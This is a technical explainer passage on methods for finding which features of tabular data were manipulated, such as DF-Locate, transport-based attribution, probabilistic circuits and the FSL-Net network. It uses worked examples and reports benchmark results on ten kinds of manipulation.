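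Four tree-based classifiers gave similar results, and Barrabés and colleagues picked the random forest because it trained much faster. Logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier did worse. Both use a weighted sum of the features, which is sensitive to a shift in a column's mean but usually not to a change in its variance or correlations.

### A worked example

In this example, six independent sensors, A to F, have normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, and each sample has 1,000 rows. Somebody has raised A by 2 and B by 1 in the query. The true distance is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Δ is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. With both shifts, Δ is √5 and the distance is 0.74. Removing A lowers the distance to 0.38, and removing both A and B lowers it to 0. The estimates and importance scores below are invented but follow this pattern.

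| Round | Estimated D | Importance scores | 1/d | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | A 0.52, B 0.16, C to F 0.08 each | 0.17 | A |
| 2 | 0.35 | B 0.28, C to F 0.18 each | 0.20 | B |
| 3 | 0.03 | C 0.25, D 0.24, E 0.27, F 0.24 | 0.25 | E |

In round 1, the scores of the removed features must total at least 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071. A's score alone exceeds that, so the method removes only A. B scores below the average of 0.17 in this round and stands out only after A is removed, so an analyst who flagged every feature above the average after a single round would have missed it.

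In round 3, the samples differ only by chance, but the estimate is still above 0.02, so the method also removes E. With 2,000 rows in total, the standard error of D is about 1/√2000, or 0.022, so D exceeds 0.02 by chance nearly one time in five. The method has now removed three of the six features, and it stops.

Suppose that D is 0.01 for the remaining three sensors. The three removals lowered D by 0.36, 0.32 and 0.02, so the curve bends after the second. The final list therefore contains A and B but not E. Six features give too few points for the smoothing that Barrabés and colleagues use, but the bend is easy to see without it. When the software finds no bend, it searches again with lower sensitivity. If that also fails, it keeps every removed feature on the list.

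### Where it can go wrong

Correlated features share importance. If one altered column would score 0.20 on its own, ten near-copies altered in the same way might score about 0.02 each, making them harder to distinguish from unaltered columns. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) cites several experiments in which importance scores, including the impurity scores that DF-Locate uses, became less reliable as correlation rose.

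Retraining helps because the remaining copies gain importance as the others are removed. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) recommends removing features step by step for this reason, although it analyzes a different kind of importance score and removes the weakest features first. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) also found that, when features were highly correlated, recalculating the scores after each removal worked better than ranking the features only once.

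As in the conditional tests, an unaltered feature can look suspicious because a related feature was altered. If the greenhouse's north thermometer scored highest, DF-Locate would remove it first. The south thermometer would still differ between the days, so the method would remove it too and flag both. Choosing the bend wouldn't correct the mistake, because it can only clear features removed late.

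Barrabés and colleagues show that repeatedly removing the most informative feature solves the formal task when each altered feature, taken alone, differs between the two samples. Their argument fails if an attacker shuffles several columns together, because a classifier then needs both altered and unaltered columns to find any difference. DF-Locate still located such changes well in real datasets, though they were among its weaker cases in simulations.

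The limit of half the features follows from the assumption that most features are untouched. If someone alters 60 of 100 columns, DF-Locate stops with some altered columns still in the table. Natural drift in most columns has the same effect. The owner should therefore check the last value of D. If it is well above zero when the method stops, the list is incomplete or the samples were never comparable. The published software applies a limit only if the user specifies one.

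Repeated training is slow because each round trains five forests from scratch, which adds up to 200 forests over 40 rounds. DF-Locate finished on the dog DNA data, but Barrabés and colleagues say it takes too much computation to monitor a data stream continuously.

### Dividing a transport distance among the features

Instead of asking how easily a classifier can separate the samples, an analyst can ask how far the reference rows would have to move to become the query rows. *Optimal transport* pairs the rows of the two samples so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. Once the pairs are fixed, each feature's share of the total is simple to compute:

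R_i = average over pairs of (x_i − y_i)².

For example, pairing the greenhouse's first Monday row (18, 19, 71) with its last Tuesday row (18, 14, 72) gives squared differences of 0, 25 and 1. The south thermometer accounts for 25/26 of the total, or 96%. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) extends this division to other versions of the distance with a method called WaX.

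The result depends on the pairing, and the cheapest pairing may not match what really happened. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, correct it with a few rows whose true partners are known. They first compute Σ, the average of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over the known pairs, which records the directions in which rows have moved. They then replace the ordinary distance with

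d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − y)),

where I is the identity matrix and η sets the strength of the correction. Movement in a known direction becomes cheaper, and movement at right angles to all the known directions costs the same as before. If every known pair moved in the same direction, the setting they used for sensor data would shrink distances in that direction to about a tenth. The new distance is only for choosing the pairs. The shares R_i still come from ordinary squared differences.

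This method, called ReshapeOT, was tested on air-quality readings with 9 features and household energy readings with 24. The query sample came from the same days as the reference sample but one to six hours later, so the real change in each feature was known. The methods received unpaired rows, and ReshapeOT also received five true pairs. The table gives the cosine similarity between the estimated and true shares, where 1 means the proportions are exactly right.

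| Data | Delay | Squared difference in means | Ordinary transport | ReshapeOT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air quality | 6 hours | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Household energy | 1 hour | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Household energy | 6 hours | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The correct pairing mattered. When Naumann and colleagues scrambled the five known pairs, the score for household energy after one hour fell from 0.89 to 0.72.

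The 2025 paper also compared WaX with a logistic regression classifier. On household energy readings an hour apart, WaX scored a cosine similarity of 0.51, while two ways of reading the classifier's weights scored 0.06 and 0.10. Naumann and colleagues explain that the directions that best separate two samples need not be those in which the data moved. They did not test a random forest. On a third dataset, of electricity readings, giving every feature the same share scored 0.94 after six hours, compared with 0.88 for WaX with the optimal pairing. A high cosine similarity therefore does not always show that a method works well.

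A method can do well on these tests by measuring how much each feature changed, which is different from finding the manipulated features. Suppose one column has a standard deviation of 0.01 and somebody shifts it by 0.05, while another has a standard deviation of 10 and drifts by 1. The first column is almost enough to tell which sample a row came from, but it adds only 0.0025 to the squared transport distance, while the second adds 1. Scaling the columns reduces this problem. An owner would still need a threshold, because every varying column gets some share of the distance by chance. Comparing the reference with itself could provide that threshold.

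True pairs may also be hard to get during an attack. They could come from an earlier documented fault, but a correction learned from that fault would favour pairings that resemble it, and the new manipulation may be different.

### Reading a probabilistic circuit node by node

A *probabilistic circuit* models a joint distribution using connected nodes. Each input node gives the probability of one feature's value. Product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of features, and sum nodes take weighted averages of several distributions for the same group. Every node therefore gives a probability for some group of features, and the top node gives one for the whole row.

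Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fit a probabilistic circuit to the reference and calculate each chosen node's expected output. They then compute each node's average output on the query and measure the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. To localise a change, they rank the nodes by size of difference and look at which features the top nodes cover.

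Suppose an input node describes an alarm that is off in 90% of the reference rows. The node outputs 0.9 when the alarm is off and 0.1 when it is on, so its expected average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the alarm is off in only 60% of the query rows, the average falls to 0.58, a difference of 0.24. But if the alarm had been off in exactly half of the reference rows, the node would always output 0.5, however often the alarm was off in the query rows. Another node's output might still change, but the paper acknowledges that two different distributions can have a distance of zero.

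In detection tests on five tables, the circuit was fitted to one class of rows and the query rows came from another. With 100 query rows, the method detected 98.7% of the changes, compared with 97.9% for maximum mean discrepancy. Its false alarms came mostly from imperfections in the fitted circuit, which are easier to detect with larger queries. With 1,000 unaltered rows and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was 17.8% on the tables and 82.3% on full-resolution images of handwritten digits.

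There is much less evidence for localisation. Bhumika K and colleagues show a few images of digits in which the top nodes cover plausible areas, such as the centre of the image when the reference contains zeros and the query contains eights. They do not report precision or recall for naming altered features. Because the groups of features covered by different nodes can overlap or contain one another, they call the results "localization cues rather than causal explanations". The method also handles only discrete values, so the greenhouse owner would have to bin the temperatures first.

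## Summaries learned by a neural network

DF-Locate trains new classifiers for every pair of samples it compares. A neural network can instead train once, on many datasets with known manipulations, and then handle new samples. Barrabés and colleagues published such a network, the Feature Shift Localization Network (FSL-Net), in 2025. On their benchmark, it was about as accurate as DF-Locate and 36 times faster on average.

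FSL-Net computes a list of numbers for each feature in each sample, compares the two lists, and turns the differences into a probability that the feature was manipulated.

### Three summaries of each feature

The list includes fixed statistics like those in the column-by-column tests: the mean, the standard deviation, the median, the mean absolute deviation, the averages of x² and x³, a histogram with 100 bins, and the cumulative distribution. If the cumulative distribution also uses 100 cut-offs, these make 206 numbers per feature. Barrabés and colleagues tried four more statistics, including skewness and kurtosis, but dropped them because they brought no improvement.

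Fixed statistics of a single column stay the same when somebody shuffles its values. A covariance matrix would record how columns vary together, but its size grows with the square of the number of features. For the 198,473 columns of dog DNA, it would have almost 20 billion different entries.

FSL-Net therefore uses a shallow network, the Moment Extraction Network, to capture relations between columns. In each row it computes weighted sums of neighbouring columns and replaces negative results with zero. It then averages over the rows:

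average over rows of max(0, Wx + b),

where the weights W and the constants b come from training. The network is a *convolution*, which means that it applies the same weights at every position in the table. For each feature, it uses a window of 75 columns centred on that feature. It has 64 sets of weights and so produces 64 numbers per feature.

The rest of the list comes from a deeper network, the Neural Embedding Network. It has five *residual blocks*, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Each block uses a window of only 5 columns but works on the output of the previous block, so later blocks draw on more columns. A direct path from each column to its own output helps keep the summary focused on that column. This network also processes each row separately and then averages over the rows.

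### One feature from start to finish

Suppose that a table has three sensors, A, B and C, with readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the reference, all three always agree. In the query, somebody has shuffled B's readings. One set of weights in the Moment Extraction Network gives the central column a weight of 1 and each of its neighbours a weight of −½, then adds 0.1. For B, it computes

max(0, B − (A + C)/2 + 0.1).

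The table shows the results for four invented rows.

| Row | A and C, both samples | B, reference | B, query | Output for B, reference | Output for B, query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

B's mean has not changed, but the average output has doubled. If negative results were not replaced with zero, the query outputs would be 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.3, and their average would be 0.1, as in the reference. The average of a plain weighted sum depends only on the columns' means, which shuffling doesn't change.

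A and C each have a neighbour on only one side. If a zero replaces the missing neighbour, the same weights give A and C an average output of 0.35 in both samples, so only B looks different.

FSL-Net then compares the summaries using the *normalised squared difference*,

(μ_p − μ_q)² / (‖μ_p‖ + ε).

Here μ_p and μ_q are the summaries of the reference and the query, ‖μ_p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in μ_p, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose B's list has only four numbers, the last of which is a made-up value for the output of the Neural Embedding Network. If ‖μ_p‖ is computed from just these four numbers, it is 0.63.

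| Summary of B | Reference | Query | Normalised squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Moment Extraction Network | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Neural Embedding Network | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.063 |

Maximum mean discrepancy also uses squared differences between averages, but FSL-Net keeps them separate for each feature instead of adding them up. Only the reference appears in FSL-Net's denominator, so swapping the two samples can change the result. Barrabés and colleagues also tried the plain difference, the squared difference without the division, and placing the two lists side by side, but none of these worked better.

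The differences go into the *prediction network*, which has seven more residual blocks with 5-column windows. Its last step converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For simplicity, suppose that s is −2 plus 30 times the third difference in the table and 60 times the fourth. For B, s is about 2.3 and the probability is 0.91. A feature with no differences would have a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12. FSL-Net flags every feature with a probability above 0.5, so it flags B.

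### Row order and column order

Rearranging the rows of a sample cannot change FSL-Net's output, because every learned summary is an average over rows and the fixed statistics are either averages or, like the median, computed from sorted values. Averaging also produces a list of the same length for any number of rows, so the two samples can differ in size. But the network cannot use evidence in the order of the rows, so it could not detect the repetition in a short looped recording like the one in Stuxnet.

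Column order should not matter either, since a sensor in column 3 is no more likely to have been manipulated than one in column 300. Order does not affect the fixed statistics, which use one column at a time, but the convolutions' output for a feature depends on which columns are next to it. Barrabés and colleagues shuffled the columns in every training batch to keep the network from relying on a particular arrangement. This reduces the effect of column order but is not guaranteed to remove it.

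They also tried *attention*, which lets the network combine information from any features regardless of position. The resources needed for full attention grow with the square of the number of features, which made it infeasible for large tables. A less demanding approximation ran out of memory in some configurations when they used it throughout the network. When they used it only in the prediction network, it did worse than convolutions alone.

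Column order also affects *tabular foundation models*, large networks that learn from many tables and then predict missing labels in new ones. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that reordering the columns changed the predictions of one such model, TabPFN, even though its attention mechanism is meant to prevent this. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tried 15 column orders on each of several dozen datasets. For three models, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders was between 1.5 and 2.7 percentage points, and the largest gap was about 8 points. These figures don't apply directly to FSL-Net, which does a different job, but they are a reason to check whether it flags the same features when the columns are reordered.

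### Correlated columns that lie far apart

The limited windows probably make some manipulations invisible. This is an inference from the architecture, which Barrabés and colleagues did not test.

To detect a relation between two columns, a network has to combine their values from the same row before it averages over the rows, because averaging loses the information about which values occurred together. In the Moment Extraction Network, two columns more than 74 places apart never share a window. The Neural Embedding Network covers a shorter distance. Its five blocks would extend 10 columns to either side with one convolution per block, or 20 with two. The prediction network also combines neighbouring columns, but only after the averaging.

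Suppose somebody shuffles the values in a column that is correlated only with a column 200 places away. FSL-Net cannot detect the shuffle, because the column's own distribution is unchanged and no window contains both columns. This cannot happen in a table of 38 columns or fewer, because a 75-column window centred on any column covers the whole table.

One possible remedy, also an inference, is to run FSL-Net several times, shuffling the columns before each run and using the same order for both samples. In a table of 1,000 columns, a random order puts a given partner within 37 places of the altered column about 7% of the time, so the owner would need about 30 runs for a 90% chance of this happening at least once.

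Averaging the probabilities over 30 runs would largely hide one informative run, so the owner should also look at each feature's highest probability. But the highest of 30 values will often be large by chance. Repeating the 30 runs on two halves of the reference would show how large the highest probability tends to be for features that weren't manipulated.

If the original column order has a meaning, it is worth keeping for one of the runs. In a genetic table, for example, many related columns are already close to each other because neighbouring positions in DNA tend to be inherited together.

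### Training on simulated manipulations

Barrabés and colleagues collected 1,032 tables from OpenML, a public repository, excluding any that overlapped with their benchmark. They cut very large tables into ten parts, so some of the 1,032 come from the same source. They also simulated 368 tables, half from mixtures of probability distributions and half from polynomial, sine and logarithmic functions. They used 1,350 of the 1,400 tables for training and kept 50 to monitor progress.

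They prepared each training example in five steps:

1. Shuffle the rows and columns of a table.
2. Select between 1,000 and 10,000 rows and between 8 and 256 features at random.
3. Scale each feature to run from 0 to 1.
4. Split the rows into two equal halves, a reference and a query.
5. Manipulate up to 25% of the features in the query.

They know which features they have altered, so the network can learn from its mistakes. The table lists the eight manipulations.

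| Type | What happens to an altered feature | Data | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Multiply each value by a random number between 0 and 1 | numerical | the mean falls by about half |
| T2 | Replace each x with β(1 − x) + (1 − β)x, where β is random between 0 and 1 | numerical | the mean moves to about 0.5 |
| T3 | Draw new values from the feature's reference values, separately for each altered feature | both | relations with all other features break |
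| T4 | Add normally distributed noise with a mean between −0.2 and 0.2 and a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.5, then cut off values outside 0 to 1 | numerical | the mean and the spread change |
| T5 | Pass the values through a convolutional network, then rescale them or convert them to 0 and 1 | both | the feature's distribution changes |
| T6 | As T3, but draw the values of all altered features together | both | only relations with untouched features break |
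| T7 | Replace each value with a prediction from 1 to 4 or 7 to 9 nearest neighbours | numerical | the false values are plausible |
| T8 | As T7, but predict a category | categorical | the false values are plausible |

The learned summaries are needed for T3 and T6 because these leave each feature's own distribution almost unchanged. T6 corresponds to an attacker who replays several sensors together.

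Barrabés and colleagues chose each type of manipulation with a probability inversely proportional to the network's current F-1 score for that type on the 50 monitoring tables, so the types that were hardest for the network were chosen most often. A type with a score of 0.4 would be chosen twice as often as one with a score of 0.8.

The benchmark uses different datasets and a different list of manipulations from training, so it tests whether the network can generalise. However, some of its manipulations closely resemble the training ones. Shuffling a column has almost the same effect as T3, and replacing values with nearest-neighbour predictions resembles T7 and T8. Good scores on these are weak evidence of how FSL-Net would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

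### Two losses

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The main loss is binary cross-entropy,

ℓ_CE = −Σ_k [C_k ln P_k + (1 − C_k) ln(1 − P_k)],

where P_k is the network's probability for feature k, and C_k is 1 if the feature was manipulated and 0 if not. In the example, B's probability of 0.91 adds −ln 0.91, or 0.09, to the loss. Had the probability been 0.12, it would have added 2.12.

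An auxiliary loss acts directly on the summaries. It is a ratio of squared differences between the reference and the query:

ℓ_aux = ‖μ_p,S − μ_q,S‖² / ‖μ_p,C − μ_q,C‖²,

where S stands for the untouched features and C for the manipulated ones. Barrabés and colleagues use it to make the summaries more informative and to tie each summary to its own feature. Placing S on top and C below is inferred from that purpose. Since training lowers the loss, this arrangement rewards summaries that stay the same for untouched features and change for manipulated ones. If shuffling B also changed the summaries of A and C, for example, the top of the ratio would grow.

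The total loss is ℓ_CE + 0.001 × ℓ_aux, summed over the training datasets. Barrabés and colleagues trained candidate networks for up to three days on a single graphics processor, then the best one for up to seven days.

### Conditions that training did not cover

FSL-Net's probabilities depend on how closely a new problem resembles the simulated ones. The training procedure suggests several cases in which the owner should be wary, although these too are inferences.

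Every training pair consisted of two random halves of the same table, so the network was not trained to ignore natural drift and will probably flag columns that have drifted. None of the eight manipulations is confined to a small fraction of the rows, so the network was also not trained to detect columns with only a few forged values.

The method may wrongly flag untouched features when samples are much smaller than those used in training, because the comparison formula does not include the number of rows. The training halves had 500 to 5,000 rows each. With 50 rows in each sample, the average squared difference between the means of two untouched columns is ten times as large as with 500. The prediction network could partly compensate by comparing a feature's differences with those of its neighbours.

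The training values also stayed between 0 and 1, even after manipulation. A query scaled with the reference's constants can contain values outside that range. The owner can first check for such values, then scale both samples with pooled constants before running the network.

The probabilities reflect how common manipulation was in training. Suppose that one feature in eight was altered on average, and that the probabilities are accurate under those conditions. If only one feature in 1,000 is altered in the owner's data, a reported probability of 0.6 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.01, and 0.99 to about 0.41. The cut at 0.5 therefore doesn't control the number of false flags the way a Bonferroni correction does.

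### How much each part contributes

Barrabés and colleagues trained versions of the network with some parts missing. The table gives the average F-1 score of each version after up to three days of training, except where noted.

| Parts used | F-1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed statistics with a single threshold, no prediction network | 0.307 |
| Fixed statistics and prediction network | 0.710 |
| Moment Extraction Network and prediction network | 0.742 |
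| Neural Embedding Network and prediction network | 0.783 |
| Both learned summaries and prediction network | 0.770 |
| Fixed statistics, Moment Extraction Network and prediction network | 0.855 |
| Fixed statistics, Neural Embedding Network and prediction network | 0.878 |
| All parts | 0.889 |
| All parts, seven days of training | 0.894 |

The version without a prediction network reduces the normalised squared differences for each feature to one score and flags the feature if it is above a threshold. Barrabés and colleagues tried the average and the largest difference as the score, with a range of thresholds. The best result, 0.307, came from the average with a threshold of 0.002.

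The same fixed statistics scored 0.710 with the prediction network, so they contain far more information than a single threshold can extract. Averaging loses some of that information, and the same threshold has to be used for every dataset, from DNA markers with two possible values to pixel brightness. The prediction network can instead weigh the differences according to their pattern.

This is strong evidence against using a single cut-off for everything, but weaker evidence against hand-set thresholds in general. The 0.307 baseline does not account for standard errors or the number of features. An analyst who tested the mean, variance and cumulative distribution separately, with thresholds suited to the sample sizes, would probably do better, but the ablation does not include such a version.

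The fixed statistics cannot detect manipulations that only rearrange a column's values, which make up two of the benchmark's ten manipulations for numerical data and two of its eight for categorical data. A method that scored 0 on these and 1 on all the others would average about 0.79 over the benchmark's nine numerical and three categorical datasets. The score of 0.710 is therefore not far below the best that fixed statistics could achieve, and most of the remaining improvement has to come from summaries that cover several columns.

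In images of handwritten digits, Barrabés and colleagues shuffled 5% of the pixel positions together. The means and standard deviations of those pixels hardly differed between the two samples, but the two learned summaries differed more clearly.

Removing the fixed statistics lowers the full network's score the most, from 0.889 to 0.770. Removing the Neural Embedding Network lowers it to 0.855, and removing the Moment Extraction Network lowers it only to 0.878. Without fixed statistics, adding the Moment Extraction Network to the Neural Embedding Network lowers the score slightly, from 0.783 to 0.770. The smallest gaps may be due to chance in training, since each version has only one score.

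### One embedding for a whole dataset

Other networks summarise an entire dataset in a single list of numbers. Earlier examples, such as Dataset2Vec and the Neural Statistician, were trained from scratch. *TABMF* (Kamel, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) further trains two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, on synthetic tables.

Each training step creates two versions of every table by drawing different rows and different subsets of the features. It also adds noise or applies another transformation to some of the columns. Training then pulls the embeddings of the two versions together and pushes them away from the embeddings of other tables.

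The distance between two datasets' embeddings can indicate how serious a shift is. Kamel and colleagues studied nine prediction tasks in which classifiers lose accuracy on data from a different population. They ranked the tasks by the distance between the embeddings of the original and new data, and again by the published loss of accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.933 for the TabICLv2 version, 0.917 for the TabPFN version, 0.733 for a standard collection of hand-chosen statistics, and 0.617 for Dataset2Vec. Because they tested only nine tasks, they do not treat this order of the methods as established.

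The embeddings do not show which features were manipulated. An owner could try deleting one column at a time from both samples to see which deletion brings the embeddings closest together. But the network is trained to produce similar embeddings when columns are missing or distorted, so manipulating a single feature may barely change the distance. With three-quarters of the columns removed, the TabPFN version still placed the original table among its five closest matches 94% of the time. The method also needs a column of class labels, which a set of sensor readings may not have.

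## Which manipulations are easy and which are hard to catch

Barrabés and colleagues built a benchmark for DataFix in 2023 and reused it in 2025 to compare FSL-Net with DataFix and eight other methods. The benchmark covers ten kinds of manipulation, labelled E1 to E10, so its results show in some detail what each method finds and misses.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Contents | Features | Rows |
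| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas | gas-sensor readings | 8 | 12,815 |
| Covid | Covid-19 records by US state | 10 | 9,889 |
| Energy | household energy readings | 26 | 19,735 |
| Musk2 | properties of molecules | 166 | 6,598 |
| Scene | characteristics of images | 294 | 2,407 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 784 | 70,000 |
| Cosine | values of cosine functions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Polynomial | values of quadratic functions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
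| Phenotypes | traits of people in the UK Biobank | 1,227 | 31,424 |
| Dilbert | pictures of rotated objects | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Founders | human DNA | 10,000 | 4,144 |
| Canine | dog DNA | 198,473 | 1,444 |

Three of the twelve datasets (Phenotypes, Founders and Canine) are categorical and the other nine are numerical. In one random half of each dataset, Barrabés and colleagues altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the features, chosen at random. Some manipulations come in three strengths, which makes ten versions for numerical data and eight for categorical data. Across all twelve datasets and the three fractions, this gives 342 comparisons.

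The problems vary widely in size. A quarter of the features means two columns in the gas data and almost 50,000 in the dog DNA data, where each half has only 722 rows. Each method could run for up to 30 hours per experiment on 12 processor cores.

### The ten manipulations

All values lie between 0 and 1 before the manipulation. The last column combines the benchmark's results with what follows from the definitions.

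| Type | What happens to an altered feature | Data | What stays the same | What catches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | Replace each value with a random number between 0 and 1 | numerical | usually nothing | almost any method |
| E2 | Replace each x with 1 − x | both | the variance, and relations among altered features | tests of means or shares, unless the feature is symmetric |
| E3 | Shuffle each altered feature separately | both | each feature's own distribution | methods that use relations between features |
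| E4 | Add or subtract 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 at random, then cut off values outside 0 to 1 | numerical | the mean, approximately | tests of variance if the noise is large, close partners if it is small |
| E5 | Round to 0 or 1 | numerical | values already at 0 or 1 | histograms and cumulative distributions |
| E6 | Swap 0 and 1 in 20%, 40% or 60% of rows | categorical | the shares of 0 and 1, if they were equal | tests of shares, or relations if the shares were equal |
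| E7 | Pass the values through a neural network, then rescale them or convert them to 0 and 1 | both | depends on the network | usually single-feature tests |
| E8 | Shuffle all altered features together | both | each feature's own distribution, and relations among altered features | methods that compare altered features with untouched ones |
| E9 | Replace each value with a prediction from its nearest neighbours | numerical | the mean and many relations, approximately | DataFix did best |
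| E10 | As E9, but predict a category | categorical | many relations, approximately | FSL-Net, and sometimes tests of shares |

Random replacement (E1) is easy to catch because it usually changes a column's mean, spread, histogram and relations with other columns. A pixel that is blank in nearly every image has a mean near 0, and E1 raises it to about 0.5.

Reversing a column (E2) can be just as obvious, or it can leave no trace in the column itself. If 10% of dogs carry a DNA variant, reversing the column raises the share to 90%. If half carry it, the share stays at 50%, and the only evidence is that the column's correlations with untouched columns change sign.

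The same applies to E6. Swapping 0 and 1 in 20% of rows raises the share of 1s from 10% to 26% in one column but leaves it unchanged in a column where it is 50%. The swaps multiply the balanced column's correlations with untouched columns by 0.6. Swapping 40% of rows multiplies them by 0.2, and swapping 60% multiplies them by −0.2.

Both kinds of shuffling keep every column's values, so no single-feature test can detect either. E8 leaves slightly less evidence than E3, provided that most altered features still have close partners among the untouched ones. If 250 of 1,000 features are altered, E3 breaks the relations in about 219,000 pairs of features, and E8 in 187,500.

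### Small random noise

Noise of random sign (E4) raises the variance but hardly changes the mean. Suppose a thermometer's readings range from 5 to 30 degrees over a year and, after scaling to 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25. Noise of 0.02 amounts to half a degree up or down and raises the variance by only 0.64%, from 0.0625 to 0.0629. With 100 features and the Bonferroni threshold of 3.48 standard errors, a test of variances would need about 1.2 million rows in each sample for an even chance of flagging this, but the largest dataset in the benchmark has 35,000 rows in each half. Noise of 0.05 raises the variance by 4% and takes about 31,000 rows to flag, while noise of 0.1 raises it by 16% and takes about 2,200.

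A closely correlated feature makes even small amounts of noise detectable. Suppose a second thermometer hangs beside the first and explains 99% of its variance (a correlation of 0.995). The first thermometer's readings then differ from their predicted values with a standard deviation of 0.625 degrees, or a variance of 0.39. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of half a degree raises this unexplained variance by 0.25, or 64%. About 200 rows are enough for an even chance of flagging the added noise.

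As with shuffled columns, it takes a third feature to show which of the two thermometers has changed.

These calculations assume smoothly distributed values, but manipulations are easier to catch in much real data. If a pixel is blank in every image, E4 moves half of its values to 0.02 and leaves the rest at 0, because it sets negative results to 0. The variance barely changes, but a fine histogram will show the new value. A fine histogram will also show new values in data from any instrument that reports only round numbers.

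### Values predicted from similar rows

E9 replaces each value in an altered column with a prediction based on the rows most similar in other respects. The forged values are plausible given the rest of the row, but they vary too little. Barrabés and colleagues explain that the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the values that could occur alongside the other features. If an altered column is independent of the others, that mean is the same in every row, so the column becomes constant.

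Averaging a few neighbours comes close to this. Let R² be the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. If the neighbours match the row closely, the average of k of them has a variance of

original variance × (R² + (1 − R²)/k).

Averaging five neighbours cuts the variance of an independent feature to a fifth but hardly changes the variance of a feature that the others predict almost perfectly. Averaging is therefore harder to find in predictable features, where small noise is easiest to find. The table compares the two manipulations, using noise of 0.02 on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the average of five neighbours. It shows how many rows each sample needs for a roughly even chance of a flag at the threshold for 100 features.

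| Variance explained by other features | Noise: rise in unexplained variance | Rows needed | Prediction: fall in total variance | Rows needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.64% | 1.2 million | 80% | 20 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 300,000 | 40% | 190 |
| 90% | 6.4% | 13,000 | 8% | 7,000 |
| 99% | 64% | 200 | 0.8% | 750,000 |

A method that models relations between features can also detect predicted values because they follow the other features too closely. If each predicted value is the average of five closely matching rows, the unexplained variance falls to a fifth of its usual level, however predictable the feature is. But in a table with hundreds of columns, the nearest rows may not be very similar, and their differences add back some of the missing variation.

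Replacing values with those from a single nearest neighbour can remove the evidence altogether. In a very large dataset, the nearest row's value is practically a random draw from the values that normally occur in similar rows, so the forged column has the right distribution and the right relations with the other columns. Barrabés and colleagues acknowledge that nearest-neighbour replacement can leave a small or undetectable shift. The benchmark still counts the column as manipulated, so a low score on E9 or E10 does not always reflect a flaw in the detection method.

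E10 can do more damage than E9 because it predicts a category instead of an average. Suppose 4% of people in the Phenotypes data have a certain trait and the other columns predict it poorly. The neighbours of a person with the trait will mostly lack it, so E10 predicts "no" for everyone, and the share with the trait falls from 4% to 0. With 15,712 people in each half, that drop is about 25 standard errors.

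In the 2023 comparison, a simple chi-square test of one column at a time scored higher than DataFix on E10. A possible reason, illustrated by the example, is that a decision tree splitting on the trait can identify only 4% of the reference rows with certainty. The split lowers the impurity of an even mix by just 0.01, from 0.50 to 0.49, so the feature may get a low importance score even though the evidence that it was manipulated is overwhelming.

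### How the methods compare

Four of the other eight methods in the comparison are conditional tests from Kulinski and colleagues, which vary in how they model the data and measure differences. The other four come from *feature selection*, the task of choosing the columns that best predict a label. Here the label is which sample a row came from.

Two of the feature selection methods score each column separately. SelectKBest compares means for numerical data and category shares for categorical data, while the mutual information method measures how well a column's value indicates which dataset the row came from. In the 2023 study, mutual information always did better than SelectKBest on numerical datasets, probably because comparing means misses changes in spread or shape. SelectKBest did better on categorical datasets. The other two methods, MRMR and Fast-CMIM, are also designed to avoid choosing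 columns that repeat each other's information.

Barrabés and colleagues report that FSL-Net had the highest average F1 score, with DataFix close behind. MRMR and Fast-CMIM were good at finding changes in individual columns but failed completely on E3 and E8. DataFix, FSL-Net and the conditional tests could all find shuffled columns.

FSL-Net matched or beat every other method on all manipulations except E4 and E9, where DataFix did better. Barrabés and colleagues attribute FSL-Net's weaker results there to the small size of the changes, and suggest that lowering the probability threshold for flagging a feature below 0.5 might help. That would also flag more untouched features, and they do not report testing it.

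FSL-Net's training may partly explain its weakness on E4. If the mean and standard deviation of the noise in its training examples (T4) were independent, only about 0.4% of those examples had noise with a mean within 0.02 of zero and a standard deviation below 0.02. In most of the others, the network could have found the altered feature from a shift in its mean or a large increase in its spread. DataFix trains its classifiers on the two samples being compared, so it doesn't depend on earlier training with similar noise.

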